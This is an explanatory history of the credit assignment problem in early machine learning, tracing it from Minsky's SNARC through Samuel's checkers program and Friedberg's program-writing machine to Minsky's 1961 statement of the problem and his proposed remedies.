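# Minsky's 1961 statement of the credit assignment problem

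## How did the first learning machines use reward?

The credit assignment problem is the problem of determining how much each of many decisions contributed to a success or failure, so that a learner changes the right ones. Suppose a player loses a game of checkers after forty moves. The player cannot tell from the result alone which moves were mistakes. The fatal mistake may have come on move twelve, and the next twenty-eight moves may have been the best available in an already lost position. The player would then learn the wrong lesson by resolving never to repeat the last few moves, or any of the forty.

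A machine that learns from results faces the same difficulty. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American mathematician who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, named it the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The Proceedings of the IRE, an engineering journal, published this survey of the young field in January 1961. Minsky knew the problem first-hand, because ten years earlier he had built a machine that learned from reward, and it had disappointed him.

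### Reinforcement and the trainer

The idea of learning from reward came from psychology. In his retrospective *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the modern field of that name, quotes the "law of effect" that the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. By the late 1940s B. F. Skinner and his colleagues at Harvard had become very good at training animals on this principle. Minsky, then an undergraduate there, respected the technique but disliked the theory. He wanted a mechanism, and the theory seemed to him to fit curves to behaviour without explaining what went on inside the animal.

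Minsky's 1961 paper describes a general scheme in which one part of the machine produces a variety of behaviour. A trainer, Minsky's word for whatever judges that behaviour, then sends reinforcement, a signal that makes the recent behaviour more or less likely in future. The trainer cannot initiate behaviour. Someone who wants to reward a rat for pressing a lever has to wait until the rat happens to press it. Skinner called this "operant" conditioning. The trainer also does not need to know how to solve the problem. It just needs to detect success or failure, or some relative improvement, and it may do so by looking only at the machine's surroundings.

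A trainer who only has to give rewards is easy to provide, but the reward signal carries little information. Barto contrasts learning from reward with learning in which a teacher supplies the correct answer and the learner reduces its error. A reward is only an evaluation, and a trainer can give one without knowing what the right action would have been. A trainer without that knowledge usually cannot identify the wrong action among fifty.

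Minsky gave a simple rule for the effect of a single signal. An animal must turn left or right on each trial, and p is its probability of turning right, which is what the trainer wants. After a reward, p becomes

θp + (1 − θ)

and after negative reinforcement it becomes

θp

where θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Reward moves p a fraction 1 − θ of the way towards 1, and negative reinforcement moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. Take θ = 0.9 and start at p = 0.5. One reward raises p to 0.55, and a negative signal on the next trial lowers it to 0.495. The two do not quite cancel, because a tenth of the distance down from 0.55 is more than a tenth of the distance up from 0.5. The formulas assume that the animal has just turned right. As Minsky noted, a reward after a left turn ought to lower p.

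The rule computes a weighted average of past signals. Let c = 2p − 1, so that c runs from −1 (always left) to +1 (always right), and let Z be +1 when the signal favours turning right and −1 when it favours turning left. Both formulas then become the same one, in which the new c is θc + (1 − θ)Z. Each signal counts θ times as much as the one that came after it, so with θ = 0.9 a signal from ten trials back has about 35 per cent of the weight of the latest. A small θ makes learning quick, which is useful where conditions change, while a θ close to 1 makes it slower but smooths out chance variation.

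Animals and machines that follow such a rule come to match their choices to the odds. If food lies on the right in 70 per cent of trials and on the left in the rest, the animal comes to turn right about 70 per cent of the time and finds food in 58 per cent of trials. It would find food in 70 per cent if it always turned right. Minsky called the matching behaviour "certainly not an especially rational strategy", and doubted that such averaging schemes should be central to models of intelligence. He thought an intelligent learner should more often be able to learn something definite from one experience, such as that a hypothesis is wrong.

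In the left-or-right example, each signal follows a single choice, so there is no credit to divide. If a maze has fifty turns between the entrance and the food, the rule still determines how much to change a probability, but not which of the fifty turns' probabilities to change. Minsky's 1951 machine addressed this problem crudely in hardware.

### SNARC

The machine was called SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. In a recorded reminiscence, *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky dated the design to about 1949, when he was working on a version of Skinner's theory that would run on a random network of artificial nerve cells. The psychologist George Miller found a few thousand dollars for it. Dean Edmonds, a physics student Minsky had met at Princeton, knew more about electronics than Minsky did and offered to help. The two built the machine at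 Harvard.

Minsky explained how SNARC worked in Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, a video recorded in January 2011. The machine consisted of forty units in racks and was about as big as a grand piano. Its builders connected the units at random through a large plugboard. When a signal reached a unit's input, a volume control set the probability that another signal would leave its output, from zero when turned all the way down to one when turned all the way up. The positions of these controls were the machine's long-term memory and held everything it learned.

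Each unit also had a short-term memory. If a signal got through, it charged a capacitor, which then drained through a resistor over a few seconds. A capacitor that still held some charge therefore marked a unit that had fired recently.

When the machine did something its operators liked, one of them pressed a button. This started a big motor, which drove a chain that ran to all forty volume controls. A magnetic clutch connected the chain to each control only if that unit's capacitor still held a charge, so the chain turned only the controls of units that had just fired. How far a control turned depended on how long ago its unit had fired. Turning the control made the unit more likely to pass on a signal. According to *Machine, Learning, 1951* (Akst, 2019), an electrical signal from an outside circuit could replace the button, so the trainer did not have to be a person.

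SNARC was already assigning credit. Minsky supposed that perhaps twenty of its forty units would have conducted before a typical reward. The circuits could not distinguish the units that had helped from those that had merely been active, so the capacitors divided the reward according to how recently each unit had conducted.

Suppose, for illustration, that the charge decays with a time constant of 2 seconds, so that a fraction e^(−t/2) remains after t seconds, and that each control turns in proportion to the remaining charge. A unit that fired 1 second before the reward still has 61 per cent of its charge, while one that fired 6 seconds before has 5 per cent, so the later unit's control moves about 12 times as far. The later unit would get this extra credit even if it had only carried the simulated rat down the last corridor, where there was nothing to decide, and the earlier unit had steered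 the rat away from a dead end.

Recency is a reasonable guide because causes often come shortly before their effects, and over many runs a unit that helps should be active before rewards more often than one that does not. But it suits short tasks. With the same time constant, a decision made a minute before the reward would get almost no credit. Larger capacitors would give credit to earlier decisions but make it harder to distinguish between units. With a time constant of ten minutes, the changes to the two units in the example would differ by less than 1 per cent, and every unit active in the last minute would gain almost equally. Neither time constant would allow the machine to identify the losing move in a long game of checkers.

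Alan Turing had proposed a cruder method in 1948. In his "pleasure-pain" design, which Barto quotes, a machine with no instruction for its situation picks an action at random and records it provisionally. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. The machine therefore keeps or cancels good and bad guesses together, regardless of when it made them. Turing did little to develop the idea.

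### What SNARC learned

Minsky and Edmonds tried their machine, SNARC, on a copy of a maze by Claude Shannon. Shannon's own maze-running mouse, Theseus, used relays and did not imitate nerves. SNARC's "rat" was electrical activity in the network, which its builders followed on an array of lights. The rat wandered at random at first, and rewards then made the correct choices more likely. An accident in the design let two or three rats run at once, and when one found a good path, the others tended to follow it. The machine had so many tubes and soldered joints that something was usually broken, but its random wiring made it tolerant of faults.

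Minsky's machine learned slowly, and in his words, "it learnt some things and it couldn't learn some other things". Almost as soon as he finished the first experiments, he concluded that the theory "wasn't good enough". On another occasion he explained that any behavior not yet shaped by reward remained more or less random, and that the machine could never form a plan. It could strengthen a route it had found by chance, but it couldn't consider a route before taking it.

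This history rests mostly on what Minsky remembered thirty and sixty years later, and his recollections include no count of trials or errors. His annotated bibliography, *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, dates a report on the hardware to January 8, 1952. Only one unit of the machine and some photographs remain. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, Minsky recalled lending the machine to students at Dartmouth College. When he thought of collecting it about ten years later, nobody could find it.

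Accounts also conflict on the details. In 2011 Minsky first said that SNARC was built in the summer of 1952, then corrected the year to 1951, the usual date. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* gives January 1952, probably from the date of the hardware report. Minsky said in one interview that the Air Force funded the work and in another that the Navy did. *The Rat Brain Built from Bomber Parts*, a hobbyist's web page, quotes him as saying the machine had 3,000 vacuum tubes, but elsewhere he said 300. The lower figure is more plausible because the design called for six tubes in each of forty units, or 240 in all. Despite these conflicts, the surviving unit supports the description of the mechanism. The claim that SNARC learned a maze has less support and is best treated as its builder's report of a demonstration.

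### From reward to prediction

In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain-model problem* (1954), Minsky tried to supply what SNARC lacked. He listed among its subjects learning in neural networks, changes in synapses, memory as circulating signals, and secondary reinforcement, which is reward that a machine gives itself when it detects signals that have often preceded the trainer's reward.

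Minsky's other addition was prediction. He proposed a second memory that would record, after each response, what the stimulus had been. In a new situation, the machine could search this memory for the likely result of each possible reaction and avoid any with unpleasant associations. He wanted a machine that "would look ahead and predict what would happen" and then compare the predictions. With a usable memory of consequences, a machine could reject a bad move without making it, whereas SNARC had to act and wait for the button.

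It is hard to judge from Minsky's later descriptions how far the thesis got with this. In *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, Minsky (2011) described 300 or 400 pages on how networks might generate hypotheses and test them by their predictions, but said he no longer clearly remembered what was in it. He never published it as a book or article, and believed that no one had followed up its ideas. He had hoped that a large enough random network with enough loops for memory might by luck acquire the ability to imagine things. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he could not afford to build.

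In 1954, the year of Minsky's thesis, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reward. According to Barto, their next paper, in 1955, dealt entirely with classifying patterns, a task that does not require learning by trial and error. Minsky was also moving away from learning by reward. In Web of Stories' *The end of my PhD on learning machines*, he described his conversion to "higher-level symbolic reasoning systems", which he dated variously to about 1954 and to 1956 or 1957. He now wanted to begin with the highest functions of a thinking machine and work down to the parts that would support them.

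*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* reflects that change. Minsky wrote several pages about reinforcement in it without naming SNARC. He cited the sixth chapter of the thesis, where he had suggested rewarding a machine for novel predictions that come true, and described Farley and Clark's early work as "often unknowingly duplicated". His working example of a machine that could learn something at every move of a long game was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM.

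## How did Samuel's checkers player decide what deserved credit?

Arthur Samuel wrote his first checkers program for an IBM computer in 1952 and had a version that learned by 1955. In July 1959, eighteen months before Minsky's paper, he published the method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, where he distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. A designer could reward and punish a randomly connected network, as Minsky had tried with SNARC, or write a highly organized program that could learn only specific things. Samuel thought the second approach was much more efficient, although it required a new program for each task.

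Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. A computer could not follow a move's consequences to the end of the game, so it needed an earlier sign of whether it was doing well. Samuel's program got that sign by comparing its evaluations of the board at different moments.

### Scoring a position

The program judged a position with a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum of features of the board:

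score = P + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

P is the piece advantage, in which a king counts one and a half times as much as an ordinary man. Each x compares the two sides on another feature, such as how many squares they can move to or how many men they have in the center. Each w is a weight that the program learned. The program used 16 of these features at a time, from a list of 38, and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it put a mark against the active feature that looked least useful. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

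Samuel did not let the program alter P, the piece-advantage term. P defined the task: if he had reversed its sign, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. The other features on the list mixed ideas from checkers experts, combinations of simpler features, and a few measures Samuel had found more or less by accident. He had no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own features, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he blamed the man-made list for the plateau the method soon reached.

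To choose a move, the program looked at least three turns ahead, and further where captures were pending. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines of play and worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of 12 and −6, and another allows replies leading to 3 and 5. The moves are worth −6 and 3, so the program plays the second, even though the first might have led to the best position. The current position also takes the value 3, which is called its backed-up score.

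### Delta

Samuel called the learning version of the program Alpha. To improve the polynomial it used to judge positions, Alpha needed a way to measure how good its judgements were, but it had only the same polynomial to measure them with. Samuel called this a "logical difficulty". He got round it by using look-ahead, since a crude polynomial does less harm the further ahead the program looks. A polynomial that counts little besides pieces cannot detect a trap, but looking a few turns ahead may reach a position in which a man has already been lost to the trap, where even a crude count is right.

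Alpha saved its plain score for each position that arose in play. At its next turn, it computed the backed-up score of the new position and subtracted the saved score of the old one to get delta. Suppose Alpha had scored a position at 10, and after its own move and the opponent's reply the backed-up score was 16. Delta was then +6, so the old score had apparently been too low. The terms that had raised it should have had more weight, and the terms that had lowered it should have had less. When delta was negative, the corrections went the other way. Samuel was trying to make the score of the current position resemble the score at the end of the most probable line of play. A polynomial that did this perfectly would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

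This let Alpha learn at almost any point in a game, without waiting for the result. It also removed much of the delay that had limited SNARC, because a judgement and the evidence against it were only a few moves apart.

### From delta to weights

Alpha did not change the weights directly. For each term it kept a running correlation, C, between the sign of the term's contribution to the saved score and the sign of delta. As Samuel's formula has it, C becomes

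C + (1 − C)/N

if the two signs agree, and

C − (1 + C)/N

if they differ. N stands for the number of times the program had used the term. Take a term with a correlation of 0.25 and N = 16. If its sign agrees with delta's, the correlation rises by 0.75/16, to about 0.297. If not, it falls by 1.25/16, to about 0.172. A correlation that fell below zero made the program reverse the sign of the term.

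This is the running average from Minsky's left-or-right rule, with θ equal to 1 − 1/N. N determines how quickly old results lose influence. If N had been the actual number of uses, it would have started at 1, and a new term's correlation would have been +1 or −1 after one move and might have fallen to 0 after the next. Samuel avoided these swings by treating each new term as if the program had already used it 16 times and found no correlation, so the first result moved the correlation only to +0.0625 or −0.0625. N stayed at 16 until the term had actually been used 32 times, then rose to 32, 64, 128 and finally 256. Without a limit on N, the thousandth result would have counted for only a thousandth of the average, and correlations from Alpha's early, bad games would have been slow to change. A result loses half its influence after about 11 later results when N is 16, and after about 177 when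 N is 256.

The correlations then determined the weights. The term with the highest correlation got a fixed maximum weight, and the program scaled the others down from it in powers of 2, which spread them over a wide range. In the weights that Samuel published after 42 games, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18, leaving aside its sign. A term with a correlation of 0.19 had a weight of 2^8, about a thousandth as much. (The formula in the body of the paper would make the leading weight only four times the other, so the program evidently used a different rule for the published weights.)

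Delta did not show which term had caused an error. If the score rose because Alpha controlled the center, every other term that was positive at that moment gained too. The program relied on repetition to separate them, since a useful term should agree with delta more often than an irrelevant one. Samuel wrote in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), the draft of an epilogue to his checkers papers, that in any one instance the program had to credit or debit all its parameters more or less indiscriminately. He called the fact that it improved at all "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit".

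### What the result of a game decided

Alpha played against Beta, a copy of the program that kept the same polynomial for a whole game. Afterwards, a neutral part of the program determined which had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks (the usual limit) the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero.

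Samuel described this reset as "drastic and arbitrary". He thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, where small steps could leave Alpha stuck on a minor one. He meant the reset to move Alpha off such a peak, but it applied to the leading term whether or not that term had caused the losses.

The program assigned credit at two levels. Delta changed the weights during play, about 20 times in an average game of 68 moves. The final result determined only whether to keep the polynomial as a whole. Alpha never used a loss to work out which of its 34 moves had been bad, so Samuel largely avoided the question of how to divide the blame for a defeat.

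### The first 28 games

Samuel began the first series of tests with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | at least 8 |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 |

Alpha's wins are a poor guide to how well it played, because each win improved its opponent. Alpha lost five of the last seven games, but Samuel thought it was playing better than ever by then. He called its play "extremely poor" in the first seven games. Some fairly good amateurs who played the machine during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

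Alpha's learning was erratic, however. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so that a feature that had counted most in a position's favor now counted most against it. Samuel concluded that the procedure worked, and surprisingly fast, but was "none too stable".

### Misassigned credit

Samuel found several causes of this instability, including bad play by the opponent. If Beta or a human player blundered, Alpha's score rose, delta was positive, and Alpha credited features of its own position for the opponent's mistake. Samuel therefore limited the changes the program made when delta was positive. If the saved score had been above zero, the program now changed only the terms that had reduced it, and if the score had been below zero, only the terms that had raised it. When delta was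 negative, the program still changed every term that had contributed to the score.

Another cause was the minimum that Samuel had set for delta to stop the weights from responding to trivial variations. Below this minimum, the program changed nothing. Quiet moves that prepare an attack seldom alter the score much, so Alpha learned nothing from many of the positions in which it made them. It learned from the position just before the score jumped. In Samuel's words, this caused a "misassignment of credit" to positions that permitted "spectacular moves", when the credit belonged to earlier positions that had permitted the "necessary groundlaying moves".

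Suppose the minimum delta is 5 and four successive positions, A, B, C and D, score 0, 2, 4 and 12. (For simplicity, let the plain and backed-up scores be the same.) The deltas are 2, 2 and 8. Only the last exceeds the minimum, so the program adjusts its weights according to the features of C. If Alpha won its advantage by the way it arranged its men at A, the features of A get no credit.

Samuel fixed this by lengthening the stretch of remembered play until delta passed the minimum. The program now kept position A and compared each later position with it, getting deltas of 2, then 4, then 12. At 12, the program corrected the weights according to the features of A and started again from D.

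Samuel had earlier found it dangerous to compare positions far apart, because the polynomial's weights could change in between. Part of delta would then reflect that change rather than the change on the board. In early experiments, this had caused oscillations like those in an electrical circuit with delayed feedback. The new procedure avoided the problem by keeping the weights fixed while delta was below the minimum.

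But the remedy could assign credit too early, to A when the decisive preparation came at B or C. Samuel acknowledged this and tried to reduce the risk by scoring the saved position with its own short look-ahead, which removed errors from pending captures and let him lower the minimum a little. He called the longer span "most effective", but admitted that "no precise way has yet been devised to insure the correct assignment of credit".

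Both versions of the program chose which position to credit by how much the score had changed, and neither could determine which move had caused the change. To do so, the program would have had to go back to A, B and C, try other moves, and see whether the advantage still appeared.

### The second 28 games

Samuel made two other important changes before the second series. New terms had been entering the polynomial too often and rising to the top on too little evidence, so he cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32. Beta also now adopted Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games, since a single win might be luck.

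In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The weights were much steadier. After 13 or 14 games the program corrected many terms that had started with the wrong sign, and by game 31 or 32 the weights were beginning to settle.

Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial less often in the second series, partly because of the new rule and partly because a programming error disabled the adoption procedure during some of the tests. Alpha therefore often played a weaker opponent than it would have under the old rule, which could account for some of its extra wins. Alpha also began with terms chosen based on the first series, though not with their old weights. Because Samuel changed several things at once, the results do not isolate the effect of the new treatment of credit. The steadier weights are better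 evidence of improvement than the score in games, but introducing new terms less often would have steadied them anyway. Samuel said he had not run enough games to prove the procedure completely stable.

The program also remained weak where results came late. It played a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Such an ending can take many moves in which nobody gains a piece, so delta probably gave the program little to learn from. Samuel had more success in endings with rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their backed-up scores. If a later search of three turns ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already took account of three further turns. Over many games, this carried information about an outcome back to earlier and earlier positions. Samuel concluded that rote learning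 helped most when results were long delayed, and that adjusting weights by delta worked best otherwise. But rote learning needed too much memory to cover the middle game. He had saved about 53,000 positions and estimated that he would need at least 20 times as many.

### Scores that agree with themselves

Delta measures whether two of the program's judgements agree, not whether they are right, a problem Samuel noted in a footnote. If the program kept only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, every position would score the same and delta would always be zero. Nothing would then prompt the program to change its polynomial, even though it was useless for choosing moves. Samuel wrote that the forced inclusion of the piece-advantage term "prevents this". Losing a man changes P, so the program gets a nonzero delta if it fails to foresee the loss.

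Later specialists in reinforcement learning have judged that the fixed term makes the failure less likely but does not rule it out. The program could in principle set its other weights to cancel P. Several of Samuel's features counted men on particular squares, so they tended to rise and fall with the number of pieces, and with negative weights they would offset part of the piece advantage. Exact cancellation would require a combination of features that matched the piece count in every position. Samuel's list may not have contained one, but his word "prevents" was still too strong.

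The method lacked a fixed value for the end of the game, because the program never corrected its score for the last position to match the actual result. That correction would have tied its judgements to winning and losing, and earlier scores would gradually have come into line. Samuel came close to this in one respect, because he quadrupled the effect of any delta large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss, but that depended on the look-ahead finding the win or loss.

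The objection also suggests another explanation for Alpha's losing streaks. Samuel assumed that they meant Alpha was stuck on a minor peak, and that setting its leading weight to zero freed it. Alpha may instead have drifted towards a polynomial whose scores were consistent with one another but had little to do with winning. The reset would then have helped by disrupting that consistency. Samuel's published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

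## What did Minsky say the problem was, and how did he propose to manage it?

Samuel's delta gave his program something to learn from at almost every move. Minsky considered the general case, in which a machine may find out only at the end whether it has succeeded. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* covers search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky raised the problem near the end of the part on learning, under the heading "The Basic Credit-Assignment Problem for Complex Reinforcement Learning Systems".

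Minsky wrote that playing chess or checkers has a definite test of success, as does writing a computer program. But each success or failure follows "a vast number of internal decisions". If a run succeeds, he asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Besides the moves on the board, these decisions include the machine's earlier choices of which goals to pursue and which lines of play to examine, and any of those choices may have been the bad one.

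### Newell's doubt

The question owed much to Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who had described a design for a chess-playing machine in a 1955 paper. In a long passage that Minsky quoted, Newell wrote that it was "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose, or draw'" for a machine to learn anything in the time available. A rough calculation supports him. A result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A machine with a million such questions to settle would need more than 600,000 games, even if it extracted everything from each result.

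Newell therefore wanted his machine to get much more information from each game. It would break the problem into goals and subgoals, which are intermediate aims that it can judge before the whole task ends. Depending on whether it achieved a goal, it would reinforce or inhibit the rules that had proposed the subgoals, since it could use those rules again in other positions. Other parts of the machine would learn from other events. An opponent's move, for example, would let it check its estimate of the likely replies. Newell concluded that the more mechanisms the machine had, the more information it would get to learn from. Minsky was "in complete agreement" with this approach.

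Newell had described the difficulty in chess. Samuel had encountered it in checkers and had already written about assigning credit for a change in delta, in a passage Minsky cited in a footnote. Minsky named the problem and, by using program writing as an example alongside board games, extended it to any machine that learns complex tasks from reward. He had the impression that many people working on "self-organizing" systems and random neural nets did not feel the problem's urgency.

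### A million decisions

Minsky asked whether a machine that wins a chess game after a million decisions could give each decision a millionth of the credit. He answered that it could if the parts receiving the credit were independent enough of one another. One of his examples was the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine for recognizing patterns, which classifies a picture by adding up the weighted votes of many simple detectors. A detector's vote counts for the same amount however the others vote. If it tends to vote the right way, this will show up over many pictures, even though it shares each reward with every other detector that voted the same way.

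Such a machine can also grow without becoming much harder to train. Minsky noted that when a machine improves by small steps, the effort of finding the right direction for the next step grows only in proportion to the number of quantities it can adjust. But he thought systems whose parts were this independent had "correspondingly weak" problem-solving ability. A perceptron can weigh the evidence from each detector separately, but it cannot extract information that lies only in the combination of detectors. Minsky's example was the class of figures with two separated parts. Whether two shapes are joined depends on the whole path between them, and he thought a perceptron with random connections could probably never learn to recognize this class.

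In harder problems the decisions form hierarchies, so the value of one decision depends on those above it. A chess player may carry out an attack perfectly when it should have been defending. Blaming every decision for the loss would then make the player worse at attacking. The method relies on such errors cancelling out over many games, and the machine must change very little after each game so that they do no lasting harm in the meantime. Minsky wrote that the running times "would become fantastic" if the changes were small enough to make success probable.

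A small example shows how much the structure of a task matters. If a machine makes 20 yes-or-no decisions and its score is the number it gets right, it can try one set of answers, then reverse each answer in turn and see whether the score rises or falls. After 21 trials it knows all 20 answers. If it instead receives a signal only when all 20 are right, reversing one answer usually changes nothing, because some other answer is still wrong. The machine will have to try about half of the 1,048,576 combinations on average.

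Minsky argued informally, relying on an earlier experiment meant to make a machine learn to write programs. He did not define a hierarchy precisely, calculate a running time, or show that every way of dividing credit must fail when decisions depend on one another.

### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Richard Friedberg was a Harvard medical student who spent part of the summer of 1957 at IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie, New York. He wanted a machine that could work out how to do a task without being given a precise method. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner".

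The tasks were very simple. In one that Minsky described, Herman had to take two bits from storage, compute their AND (which is 1 only if both bits are 1) and put the answer in an assigned place. Herman generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it and recorded whether it had worked. It then used the result to grade the instructions, and for each of the 64 places in the program, it came to favor the instruction that had most often been present when a program succeeded.

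Friedberg reported "limited success" when he published the method in January 1958. He told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had solved the problems he gave it, but added, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about." By Minsky's account, the machine took about 1,000 times longer to find working programs than it would have taken by drawing programs at random until one worked.

Learning could do worse than chance because of a difficulty with searching by small steps, which Minsky and his colleague Oliver Selfridge had named the "mesa phenomenon." In many hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. A map of performance would then consist mostly of flat tops and plains, like a desert with mesas, and a machine that took small steps would wander without finding which way was up. Samuel had worried that his program would get stuck on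 a minor peak, but Minsky thought that in really difficult problems the more basic trouble was finding any significant peak at all.

When one of Herman's programs failed, another that differed from it in only one of its 64 instructions would almost always fail too, so testing it yielded very little new information. A completely new program would at least be an independent attempt. Minsky wrote that the machine had not taken large enough steps because it changed only one instruction at a time.

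Minsky also found that the machine gave credit to the wrong units, a fault that larger steps would not have fixed. An instruction to store a result is useful just after the step that computes it and useless before that step. If the machine scores the instruction by how often it appears in successful programs, the score averages over all the programs that may surround the instruction, so it is little help in deciding when to use it. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. Since these groups combine into larger ones, he did not expect rewards for individual instructions to work well.

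### The dispute over the second experiment

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine. They changed the program generator and how it responded to success, and they sometimes gave it useful instructions to start with. Minsky reported that, with these changes, the machine did only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and colleagues also ran versions that did not score instructions. Because the versions with scoring generally did better, they concluded that scoring individual instructions could help a machine learn.

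Minsky rejected this conclusion. He thought each improvement could have worked just by making the search take larger steps, that is, by making it more random. A machine that does much worse than chance will improve if it becomes more like chance, whether or not it learns anything. He wanted to see the learning mechanism do better than chance before he accepted that it worked.

Friedberg and colleagues compared the machine with a copy that lacked scores, which is a fair way to test whether scores help that machine. But Minsky compared it with drawing programs at random, which is a better test of whether anyone should use the method. Scoring could have improved the machine and still left it worse than random drawing. Minsky had no experiment that separated the effect of larger steps from the effect of scoring, so his explanation was plausible but untested. He was right about whether to use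 the method, since a learning method that does worse than chance on the easiest problems gives no reason to expect success on harder ones.

Friedberg and colleagues had more success in a related study of automatic debugging, in which they divided problems into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty. Minsky called this "real success", and their method was close to what he recommended. But he pointed out that the demonstration used no reinforcement. The study is evidence that dividing a problem makes the search for a solution easier, but it doesn't show how a machine should divide credit among the parts.

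### Rewarding parts of the task

Minsky wrote that designers could "manage" the credit assignment problem, but he did not claim to have solved it. He thought that for complex problems, designers would have to define success "in some rich local sense", so that a machine could learn from parts of a task before finishing the whole.

His arithmetic for this comes from the part of the paper on planning. Suppose a problem offers 10 choices at each step and takes 20 steps to solve. A blind search may need 10^20 trials. Now insert four intermediate goals, evenly spaced, so that the solution becomes five stretches of four steps each. Each stretch needs at most 10^4 trials, and since the machine can complete one before starting the next, the numbers add instead of multiplying. The total is 5 × 10^4, or 50,000 trials. Even a machine that chose its goals badly a million times before finding good ones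 would come out far ahead. If every failed attempt cost the full 50,000 trials, it would still need about 2 billion times fewer than the blind search. (Minsky put the saving at perhaps 10^10.)

Intermediate goals also make credit easier to assign. When the machine completes a stretch, it has four decisions to consider instead of 20, and a failure in the third stretch does not count against the decisions that completed the first two. The calculation assumes that the four goals lie on a path to the solution and that the machine can recognize when it reaches each one.

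The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program design by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, found such goals by comparing its current state with the target state. In an example that Minsky reviewed, GPS starts from the statement "S, and if not P then Q" and has to derive "Q or P, and S". It first detects that S is on the wrong side, looks up "change position" in a table, and finds a rule that swaps the two halves. It next finds an "if" where the goal has an "or", and the table supplies a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". A last swap gives "Q or P". GPS can test each step by checking whether the difference is gone, so it can evaluate a rule before the proof is finished. Minsky noted that how well this works depends on how specific the entries in the table can be.

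### Rewards from the machine itself

If nobody has given a machine intermediate goals, it might learn to recognize progress from its own experience. For this, Minsky returned to secondary reinforcement, in which the machine rewards itself, and had a separate unit, U, supply the rewards. U learns to respond to signals that regularly precede reward, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a signal that regularly preceded food.

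If a light usually comes on shortly before the trainer gives a reward, U begins to reward whatever turns on the light. If U can also learn from its own rewards, a bell that usually precedes the light becomes rewarding too, and credit can pass back along a chain of events to decisions made long before the trainer's signal. SNARC could not have done this, since its capacitors kept a record for only a few seconds. Minsky thought that a machine that learned this way might eventually do without the trainer if its early training had been realistic.

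The same independence makes the scheme risky. Minsky warned that "the values of the system may drift" to a state that no longer served its purpose. Once U learns from rewards that it issued itself, the light can strengthen the value of the bell, and the bell the value of whatever came before it, even if the trainer has stopped giving rewards. The machine could then spend its time ringing bells. Minsky described this as a positive feedback loop that would have to be stabilized, but he did not say how. He suspected that the difficulty was profound and might explain why experimenters found it very hard to demonstrate long chains of this kind in lower animals. Samuel's program had a similar weakness, because its scores could agree with one another while no longer predicting wins.

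Minsky also wanted to apply U to situations that had not happened yet. For this the machine would need a second unit, P, to predict the result of an action, an idea he had pursued in his thesis. U could then judge the predicted result. P would be comparatively easy to train, because the machine can check a prediction as soon as it has acted, without a trainer, by comparing it with what happened. Minsky regarded Samuel's delta as a simple example of learning from expectations. Good predictions would not make U's task easier, however, because even if P predicted the light perfectly, U would still have to judge whether the light was worth having.

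### Training sequences

Minsky's remaining remedy was to choose the order of the problems. He was convinced that no learning scheme could be very generally useful unless it built on its earlier results. He wanted a training sequence in which the machine could solve the first problem in reasonable time with what it started with, and each later problem with fairly simple combinations of methods it had already learned.

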